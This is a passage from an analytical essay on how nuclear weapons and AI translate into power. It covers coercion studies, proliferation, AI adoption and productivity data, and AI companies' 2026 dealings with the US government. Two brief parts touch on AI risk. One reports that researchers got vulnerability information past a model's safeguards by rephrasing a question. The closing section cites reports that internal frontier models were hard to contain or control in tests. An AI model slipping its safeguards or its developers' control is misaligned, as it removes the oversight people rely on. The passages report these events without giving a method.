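The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that this condition had transformed international politics. Until 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Now even the side that was losing a war could destroy the other's society, so military victory no longer brought safety. Jervis concluded that the superpowers would stay at peace, crises would be rare and neither side would press its advantages to the limit. He added, in a passage quoted in the essay *Variable MADness*, that political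 outcomes would "not be closely related to either the nuclear or the conventional balance". On this view, once a state can retaliate, a thousand more warheads give it almost no more power.

The superpowers often behaved as if Jervis were wrong. They kept building more accurate missiles to destroy each other's weapons and spent heavily on tracking each other's submarines. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, reviews four recent books that use such behaviour to argue that nuclear weapons did not end competition between great powers. He answers that parts of their arguments support Jervis, because the fear of a war escalating by accident still restrains leaders. The arms race is strong evidence against Jervis's theory as a description of military planning, but weaker evidence against his claim about outcomes, because a state can waste money on weapons that bring it no political advantage.

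### Do nuclear weapons help to coerce?

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act, while compellence means making an opponent do something, such as leaving a territory or releasing prisoners. Compellence is the harder test of whether a weapon brings power. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

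Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded in 10 of 49 cases (20 percent), compared with 32 percent for those without them. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent. After adjusting for the stakes, conventional strength and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. Their results suggest that nuclear weapons give challengers no advantage, not that they are a handicap.

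Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this to the weapon's limited uses. A nuclear strike would ruin any territory the attacker wanted to capture, and would turn much of the world against the attacker. The state making the threat has also usually managed without what it demands, so its threat to accept these consequences is hard to believe. Argentina refused to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons, and Iran held American hostages in Tehran despite the US arsenal.

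Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached a different conclusion from 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. The side with more warheads was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional forces. Kroenig treats a crisis as a contest in running risks. In simplified form:

Highest acceptable risk of war = value of winning / cost of nuclear war

Suppose two states value victory equally, but one would lose 100 times that value in a war and the other 200 times. The first will accept a risk of war of up to 1 percent and the second only 0.5 percent, so the second should back down first. A larger arsenal can reduce its owner's expected losses, for example by destroying some enemy weapons before they are launched.

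Jervis's argument implies that leaders do not distinguish finely between two outcomes when both are catastrophic. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Charles Glaser similarly objects that Kroenig's later book does not overcome the older case against nuclear superiority. Kroenig's formula is logically sound, but a president probably could not tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.5 percent risk in the middle of a crisis.

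The data are also disputed. Sechser and Fuhrmann note that the superior side won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises and liken this to a coin flip. This understates his result, because their own table shows that eight crises had no winner and that the inferior side won alone in only two, over the Berlin Wall in 1961 and Angola in 1975. Their more serious objection is that some of the victories, such as the one in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, were successes of deterrence and so provide little evidence about compellence.

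In *Survivability not Superiority* (2013), Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reran Kroenig's analysis. His 52 observations come from 26 pairs of states, each counted from both sides, but an error had sorted them into only 17 groups. Correcting this and adjusting for the small sample raised the probability of so strong a result arising by chance from 0.3 percent to about 7 percent. That change would not discredit the finding by itself. The finding's dependence on disputable judgements, such as whether India had more warheads than Pakistan in 1999, is a bigger problem. Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning and having a secure second-strike capability, but warned against firm conclusions from so few cases.

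In a blog debate, Kroenig (2013) criticised the rival dataset in turn, because almost nothing in it predicts successful threats, and where anything does, weaker states seem to do better. He concluded that the data must be faulty. Selection could also explain the pattern. If everyone knows that a state is strong, its opponents may give way before it makes a threat, leaving on record only the threats against opponents determined to resist.

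Kroenig, Noel and Krieger gave more weight to selection, meaning which states make threats in the first place, in Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (2014). Using Sechser's data, they found that nuclear-armed states made a compellent threat about once in every 1,000 opportunities, and non-nuclear states about once in 16,000. None of the 49 threats by nuclear states was against a state with a larger arsenal. The comparison of threat rates is weak, because most pairs of non-nuclear states, such as Bolivia and Laos, have nothing to fight about and no means of reaching each other. The finding about arsenals is more interesting, but it depends on what counts as a threat. For example, in 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the western powers six months to leave Berlin, when the United States had many more warheads.

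Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, criticise both sides for studying threats or crises that mostly had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They find only ten compellent threats since 1945 that explicitly or implicitly raised nuclear use, and judge that three plausibly succeeded, against Japan in 1945, over Cuba in 1962 and against China in 1969. They argue that the nuclear balance should matter most when the threat comes as a surprise, because the target could not take it into account before entering the dispute. Japan fits this well. When both states already know about the weapons, those that stay in a crisis are usually determined, and the size of their arsenals no longer predicts which will win.

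Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, also find that superiority is associated with victory only when the two arsenals are similar in size. A vastly weaker state will usually concede before a crisis starts. If conceding would threaten its existence, however, it will run enormous risks.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it is to tell from a single case whether nuclear superiority gives a country leverage. In October 1962 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev withdrew his missiles. But the Americans also had overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba, and President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue from this and three other crises that the leaders responsible did not feel that superiority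 gave them leverage. Preble and Ruiz are campaigning against a larger American arsenal, but the deal over Turkey is hard to explain if having more warheads gave Kennedy decisive power.

The evidence suggests that nuclear weapons have a limited effect on a state's power. They make a direct attack on their owner much less likely, and surprise or very high stakes may occasionally let the owner use them to coerce another state. They have not given their owners a general ability to impose their will, and states with larger arsenals have not reliably prevailed over states with smaller ones that could survive an attack.

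### Why doubling times fail here

The usual measures of a power shift work badly for nuclear weapons. A measure based on shares shows no change between 1945 and 1948, because the United States held 100 percent of the world's warheads in both years, yet its stockpile grew from 2 experimental bombs to an arsenal of 50. The relative doubling time is undefined for these years because the Soviet Union had no warheads.

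Once the Soviet Union had a bomb, the formula gives an answer, but not a useful one. On common estimates, the Soviet Union had 1 warhead to America's 170 in 1949, and about 9,400 to 29,000 in 1968:

T = (19 × 0.693) / ln(0.324 / 0.0059) ≈ 3.3 years

If the Soviet Union had started with three warheads instead of one, T would be about 4.5 years. Two extra bombs would change the result by more than a third but would hardly have affected the balance of power. The dates when a state's options changed are more informative: when it had its first bomb, when it could first reliably deliver one to the enemy's homeland, and when it could retaliate after an attack. The Soviet Union reached these points in 1949, the late 1950s and the mid-1960s.

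### Who could get the bomb

In his adoption-capacity theory, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that two things determine how fast other states adopt a military innovation. One is its financial cost, which is lower if civilian industry already makes the main components. The other is how much an armed force must change its recruitment, training and methods to use it. According to a summary by his publisher, Princeton University Press, expensive innovations can favour states that are already rich and powerful. Cheap ones that demand new ways of fighting favour newcomers with few old habits to unlearn, and Horowitz gives suicide terrorism as an example. Very few navies have mastered aircraft carriers because they are both expensive and hard to organise.

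Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required less reorganisation, since an air force could at first drop them from bombers it already knew how to fly. The theory therefore predicts that they will spread fairly quickly among states that can afford them and hardly at all among the rest, who may look for a powerful ally instead. The first few cases fit this prediction. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, and Britain followed three years later. China fits less well, because it was very poor when it tested its first bomb in 1964. West Germany, Japan and Sweden could have afforded the bomb but chose not to build it. Cost and organisation help to explain which states could have nuclear weapons, but whether a state wanted them enough to build them depended on politics.

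### What made control possible

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they would get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty came into force in 1970.

Inspectors could look for the plants and reactors that produced bomb material. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, and separating it took enormous plants in the 1940s. Plutonium comes from reactors, which are also hard to hide. A country could copy a bomb design in secret much more easily than it could produce the material.

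Governments also owned the weapons and almost everything needed to make them, so a treaty between a few dozen governments could cover the whole field. This would be harder with AI, where private companies own most of the leading models.

Nuclear tests revealed new nuclear powers. Stalin did not announce the Soviet test of August 1949, but an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from it within days, and Truman announced it in September. This method can miss a new nuclear power, because a state can build a simple uranium bomb without testing it. The United States had never tested the design it dropped on Hiroshima, and Israel probably had its first weapons by 1967 without any known test.

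In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine countries have them today. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, along with American protection of allies and the difficulty of making fissile material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and then tested a bomb.

The treaty also put the new distribution of power into law, 23 years after Hiroshima, by letting five governments keep a weapon that most others agreed not to acquire. The conversion lag for nuclear weapons therefore ranges from nine days, if the bombs caused Japan's surrender, to 23 years.

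## How fast AI has entered use and output since 2022

Generative AI such as ChatGPT has more than a billion users. In the United States, it has reached most working-age adults about twice as fast as the internet did, but people use it in only about 6 percent of working hours. Its effect on national output so far is small, though economists disagree about the size.

### Lining up AI, computers and the internet

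*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares AI with older technologies by reusing old survey questions. In October 1984, the US government surveyed workers on whether they directly used a computer for their job. Forty years later, Bick and colleagues asked more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, employed or not, nearly the same question about generative AI, and also asked about use outside work.

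Two years after the release of ChatGPT, the first mass-market generative AI product, in November 2022, 39.6 percent of survey respondents used generative AI. Personal computers had reached 20 percent three years after their first mass-market product, the IBM PC of August 1981. The internet had reached 20 percent two years after the US government opened it to commercial traffic in April 1995.

AI's lead over the computer came almost entirely from use outside work, where 34 percent used AI, compared with 5 percent for computers at the same stage. At work the figures were close, at 27 percent for AI after two years and 25 percent for computers after three. The 2026 *Management Science* version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* has higher estimates, with 45 percent using AI overall, and concludes that AI also spread faster at work.

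The starting dates affect the result. Several popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make the computer's spread look slower. If we counted AI from 2020, starting with the earlier OpenAI model GPT-3, its spread would look only about as fast as the internet's, but few people outside the software industry could use GPT-3. The 1984 question also covered any computer, including terminals connected to mainframes that companies had owned for years, so it overstates how fast the personal computer spread.

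People who answer online surveys may be unusually keen on technology, but the resulting bias is probably small. The Pew Research Center, which sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access, found that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024. The online survey by Bick and colleagues found 29 percent some months later.

Adoption of generative AI has kept rising by roughly ten percentage points a year. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) puts it at 54.6 percent, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* gives 62 percent for May 2026. Generative AI took about three and a half years to reach 60 percent of Americans, while the internet took about seven.

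### Why 100 million users is a weak measure

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. In October, Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The two totals can't be added, because many people use both products and a monthly user may have opened the app only once that month.

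ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to *After the ChatGPT Moment* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI says the game *Pokémon Go* and the social network Threads may have reached that number faster. Neither of those products had any visible effect on who governs or who owns what.

A fixed number of users also becomes easier to reach as the world's population grows. In 1900, 100 million people were about one-sixteenth of it, and today they are about one-eightieth.

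ChatGPT spread quickly partly because companies and governments had already built most of the infrastructure it needed. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of American households, because power stations had to be built and each street and house wired. Telephones took about six decades. ChatGPT's users already had a phone or computer and an internet connection, the basic service was free, and anyone who could type a question could use it. WIPO estimates adoption lags of about 40 years for older technologies, which partly reflect the time it took to build such networks.

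The share of a population that uses a technology is a better measure, and AI is fast by that standard too. In Epoch AI's data, technologies that reached 70 percent of American households took about 40 years to do so around 1900 and 17 years around 2000. Extending the trend to 2022 gives about 8 years to reach 10 percent of households and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT alone reached 10 percent of Americans as weekly users in just under two years, and 30 percent about six months later. The trend comes from a few successful household products and counts households instead of people, but neither limitation is likely to explain a fourfold difference.

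### Hours, tasks and payments

Among Americans who use generative AI, nearly 90 percent use it every week but only about a quarter use it every day, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The share of employed adults who use it at work rose from 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Those figures come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a series that Bick and colleagues supply to FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Gallup's polling also shows a rise, although the Stanford lab notes that one recent survey found a fall.

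The share of working hours is a much better guide to intensity of use. It can be broken down as follows:

Share of all hours assisted = share of workers using AI × share of those workers' hours assisted

According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of workers who had used AI in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The share of all work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. If weekly users work average hours, AI assisted about 14.5 percent of their time at the start and 16 percent, or a little over six hours of a 40-hour week, at the end. Most of the growth therefore came from new users, while the time each user spent with AI rose slowly.

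In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed each worker the ten most important tasks in that worker's occupation and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. They surveyed nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026 (Equitable Growth, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). In 80 percent of occupations, and for 40 percent of tasks, at least one in five workers used AI. In most of these occupations and tasks the share was below half, and use varied a lot among people doing similar work.

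At home, people mostly use AI to look things up. In a Census Bureau survey of June 2025, 35 percent of adults said their household had used AI to find information, and 4.5 percent said their household had used it instead of hiring a person, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

Epoch AI reports that only 20 million of ChatGPT's 500 million users, or 4 percent, were paying in April 2025, down from 5.5 percent in January 2024. The rest mostly had weaker models, or tight limits on the best ones. Some of them may still have become heavier users, since the volume of text OpenAI's systems processed grew 50-fold in the year to October 2024, far faster than the number of users.

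### Differences between countries

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, gives a headline figure of 53 percent adoption within three years. That figure comes from surveys of Americans by Bick and colleagues and does not describe the whole world. The same chapter includes a separate measure that Microsoft uses to compare countries, which puts American adoption at 28.3 percent and ranks the United States 24th. On this measure, adoption in the second half of 2025 was 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates, 61 percent in Singapore and 44 percent in France. Richer countries generally use AI more, and use is low in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

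The United States appears to rank higher on AI adoption by companies than on use by individuals. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that US firms had the highest adoption among seven countries surveyed in mid-2026, ahead of firms in Britain, Canada and Australia, although all three countries rank above the United States on Microsoft's measure. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, attribute an important part of the adoption gaps between Europe and the United States to differences in their workers and firms. Adoption is also closely linked to how firms manage staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. A country can therefore have access to the same models as its neighbours and still use them much less at work.

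### How many firms use AI, and how deeply

Estimates of the share of firms using AI run from a quarter to nearly nine tenths. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, attributes much of this range to differences in who answers and what counts as use. The high estimates come from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and a survey of executives by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*. Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, tracks its customers' payments to AI providers. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of employers every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the latest results.

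| Source | Who is covered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, in Benaich | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, mid-2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Ramp, in Benaich | US businesses that use Ramp, September 2026 | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
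| Census Bureau, in Kent Applied | US employers of all sizes, to 1 November 2026 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% |

The Census figure best describes the typical American firm, which is very small. By contrast, more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Large firms are also ahead in the Census data. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, against 23.3 percent of those with fewer than five. Ramp's customers may adopt new technology earlier than other firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also notes that Ramp's data miss free tools and AI built into other software.

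The Census series has two breaks. Until late 2025 the question covered only AI used in producing goods or services. By that measure, use rose from 4.6 percent of firms at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to the think tank EIG. The Bureau then broadened the question to any business function, and under this wording the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Later that month an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. The next two results were similar, at 24.2 and 25.0 percent, which suggests that the new term confused few respondents.

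Firms that use AI mostly use it in a few business functions. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed Census answers from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18 percent of firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI. Of these adopters, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it to help people with existing tasks, and 2 percent reported cutting jobs. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, were rarer. In almost every function, fewer than one in ten organisations had scaled them up, according to McKinsey's 2025 survey as reported by Stanford HAI. That survey predates the much stronger agents of 2026.

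Firms have been good at predicting their own short-term use. A Federal Reserve (2026) note reports that just over 20 percent expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and the Census figure at the end of June was 21.7 percent. Only 4 percent of firms in the Stanford lab's data expect, on balance, to start using AI for the first time over the next three years. Forecasts that far ahead deserve less trust, particularly because executives can't know what the models will be able to do by then.

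### Productivity in experiments and in whole economies

Most studies of particular jobs have found large productivity gains from AI. Stanford HAI reports that customer support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14 to 15 percent more problems per hour, and that software developers using AI completed 26 percent more code changes. Less experienced workers gained the most in several of these studies.

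The evaluation group METR found in 2025 that experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI, although they thought it had helped them. METR could not repeat the result later, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. It now thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025.

Company-wide effects are harder to find. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. But a study of 12,000 European firms, also in Stanford HAI's report, found that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent.

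The time workers report saving with AI rose from 1.6 percent of all working hours in late 2024 to 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog. In their first study, Bick and colleagues calculated that savings of 1.4 percent could raise productivity across the economy by 1.1 percent. At the same ratio, savings of 2.2 percent would raise it by about 1.7 percent, or roughly half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT appeared. That would be substantial, because American productivity had been growing by about 1.4 percent a year.

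But the calculation assumes that people correctly estimate the time they save and spend it on equally useful work. Someone who finishes a report an hour early may work less that afternoon. This could explain why workers notice a gain and their executives don't, although a gain of 1 or 2 percent would also be hard for an executive to see.

National statistics don't settle whether AI has raised productivity. American productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks this may be an early sign of AI's effect. He argues that firms first spend money and effort on reorganising, which holds productivity down, and benefit later. Factories went through something similar with the electric motor. By contrast, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, estimates that AI contributes 0.01 percentage points to the growth of overall efficiency. One good year is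 weak evidence for either view, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What building data centres adds to GDP

AI also affects output through the money companies spend on it. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. This is surprisingly little for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. The reason lies in how statisticians add up GDP:

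GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips and equipment, GDP rises by only $30 million, because imports are subtracted when GDP is calculated. According to Furman, most spending on data centres goes on imports.

The stock market boom that came with AI has added about as much again, because people tend to spend more when their shares rise. Furman estimates the two effects together at about 0.6 percent of GDP and calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large". Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether or not anyone ever uses it, so these estimates reflect investors' confidence in AI more than its usefulness.

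### Software rewritten in days or months

National averages can hide big changes in particular tasks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes rewriting Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude.

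GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, used AI to rewrite the program behind its AI coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex newsletter, November 2026), the engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If so, AI cut the time by a factor of three to seven, and the labour by more.

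This is far more than the 26 percent gain in the earlier study of developers, whose AI tool mainly suggested code as they typed. But rewriting software suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one must do and automatic tests can check millions of details overnight. A hospital reorganising its wards has no comparable check. People also tend to publicise the rewrites that worked. Still, a job that used to need a team for a year may now be worth doing on a whim, and surveys of hours saved on existing work miss jobs that nobody would have attempted before.

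### From use to power

AI reached the stage of wide use among individual Americans in 2025, when more than half of working-age adults used it. It has not yet reached that stage among American firms in the Census data. 2025 is therefore a reasonable starting point for measuring AI's conversion lag for individual Americans, but the starting point for firms would have to be later.

Use is a poor guide to who controls the technology. The United Arab Emirates leads the world on Microsoft's measure of AI use, but American companies build most of the leading models. A supplier with many customers does not necessarily have power over them either. The FRED Blog reports that the share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI levelled off in late 2025, while Anthropic's share grew sharply in early 2026 and overtook OpenAI's. Firms that can switch this quickly, or pay several providers at once, are not very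 dependent on any one of them. A firm that has rebuilt its operations around one provider's agents might find it much harder to leave, which makes depth of use more relevant to power than the number of users.

Much of the benefit so far has gone to users, because the tools are cheap or free. Stanford HAI puts the American consumer surplus from generative AI, meaning its value to users beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year, or about $500 per American. That gain is spread too thinly to help one group impose its will on another. The hours saved at work could matter more, depending on whether employers use them to raise output and cut payrolls or workers keep them as free time.

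## AI companies and governments since 2022

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, have become rich very quickly since 2022. In 2026 they also made decisions about hacking and code-breaking that governments would once have expected to make. But when the US government ordered one of them to restrict its newest models, the company switched them off the same day. Nearly all the evidence is American because most frontier developers are American.

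### Revenue and valuations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, takes these revenue figures from the prospectus, except the last, which Anthropic gave to investors.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
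| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion |

Between 2023 and 2025 Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of 112. US federal revenue grew by a factor of about 1.18, from $4.4 trillion to $5.2 trillion. The relative doubling time is therefore

T = (24 months × 0.693) / ln(112 / 1.18) ≈ 3.7 months

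The figure is so low mainly because Anthropic started from almost nothing. Even in 2025 its revenue was less than a tenth of 1 percent of the federal government's, and at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 it was a little over 1 percent. Quarterly revenue growth has also begun to slow, from more than 100 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 percent in the third.

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*) and at about $1.5 trillion when it set its share price on 18 November. Its value briefly passed $2 trillion the next day (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). OpenAI's valuation rose from about $29 billion in early 2023 to $500 billion in October 2025.

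Cash is a more useful source of power for a company than its valuation, which is a guess about future profits and can collapse without changing what the company can do that day. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. Its share sale then raised another $81.3 billion, which Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) describes as a record for initial proceeds.

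Anthropic has already promised to spend about $800 billion on computing capacity, including some $115 billion with Google's cloud business. Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Other shareholders have little say, because special classes of shares keep control with the seven co-founders. The co-founders can therefore decide who gets a powerful model, but they depend on larger companies for the computers that run it.

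### Investment, railways and political spending

Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres. That is roughly 2 percent of US GDP, although some of the money goes abroad or into things like warehouses. At the peak of Britain's railway boom in 1847, railway investment was about 6 or 7 percent of national income. Relative to the economy, the four companies' planned investment is about a third as large.

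Heavy investment gave the railway companies influence over how they were regulated, but the state kept the authority to set the terms. In 1844 the companies used their many allies in Parliament to get the government to weaken a bill on railway regulation. Parliament still required them to run cheap daily trains and reserved a right to buy new lines after 21 years, and no company could build a line without an act of Parliament.

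AI companies and their backers have also started to spend on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million. The group prefers a single, light national standard to strict state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards.

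These sums are small compared with the roughly $15 billion that campaigns and outside groups spent on the 2024 federal elections, but they can matter a lot in a single primary. Their effects also partly cancel out, because the AI companies want different things from government.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations it chose so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell whether the model was much more useful for finding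 them.

States care a great deal about who can break into computers, and for a few months a company decided who received that capability. It gave defenders a head start, as it intended. But this was a weak test of the company's power against governments, because no government is known to have demanded a different list of recipients. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the advantage was also temporary, because other developers would have reached the same level in well under a year.

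In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected customers. Three days later, the US government ordered it under export control law to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger. It understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but said that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other companies' models could also find.

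Ten days before the June order, President Trump had set up a scheme for the government to examine advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The June order was mandatory, and Anthropic obeyed it while publicly disagreeing.

However, the government may not have found the problem itself. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers got information about software flaws out of Fable just by rephrasing a question, and reported this to the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and also sells rival models. If the reports are right, the government had the power to switch off the model but relied on one of Anthropic's competitors to tell it when to do so.

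The ban didn't do lasting damage to Anthropic's business. The company's revenue rose by 45 percent in the following quarter, and in November it released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2. But the precedent will probably last. Every developer now knows that the government can withdraw a model overnight without publishing its reasons.

### The cryptography episode

Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has tried to control encryption research before. In 1977 an NSA employee warned that academics who published their work might break arms export law. They published anyway, and in the 1980s the agency settled for asking researchers to send it their papers.

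From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing capacity. The administration asked them to pause, and some officials feared that China might steal the results. The NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

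On 2 December the NSA urged everyone to move quickly to new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply as investors tried to work out how serious the threat was. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI tried to ease concern with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They added that the weaknesses did not affect the new standards or pose an immediate threat.

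The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and denied that it was slowing AI.

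The government and the companies each got part of what they wanted. The government learned of the weaknesses well before the public and helped decide what to disclose and when. The companies kept the findings, the models and, as far as outsiders can tell, the freedom to continue. This looks more like a partnership than a defeat for either side. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as coordinated, and the White House passed on the companies' words along with its own.

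These findings will give less of an advantage as banks and governments change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to change theirs in the first half of 2027. A more lasting change may be that AI companies can now make the kind of discoveries that used to come mainly from universities and secret agencies. Even this is uncertain, because the NSA might already have known about the weaknesses and would not say so. In the 1970s it knew of a powerful code-breaking method that academics published only around 1990. But VandeHei writes that the companies' reports alarmed the agency, which suggests that at least some of the findings were new to it.

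### Models that companies keep to themselves

The joint statement also confirms that both companies have models that the public cannot use. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios report of 24 November 2026, describes the companies' strongest internal models as far more powerful than their public ones and hard to contain or control in tests. According to the report, many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

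A company that keeps its best model to itself can use it for research, including on the next model, while its customers and most governments use weaker ones. Outsiders can't measure the gap, and the people describing it work for companies that benefit from appearing to be far ahead. Still, the cryptography findings are a concrete result of such models, and the government learned of them because the companies reported them.

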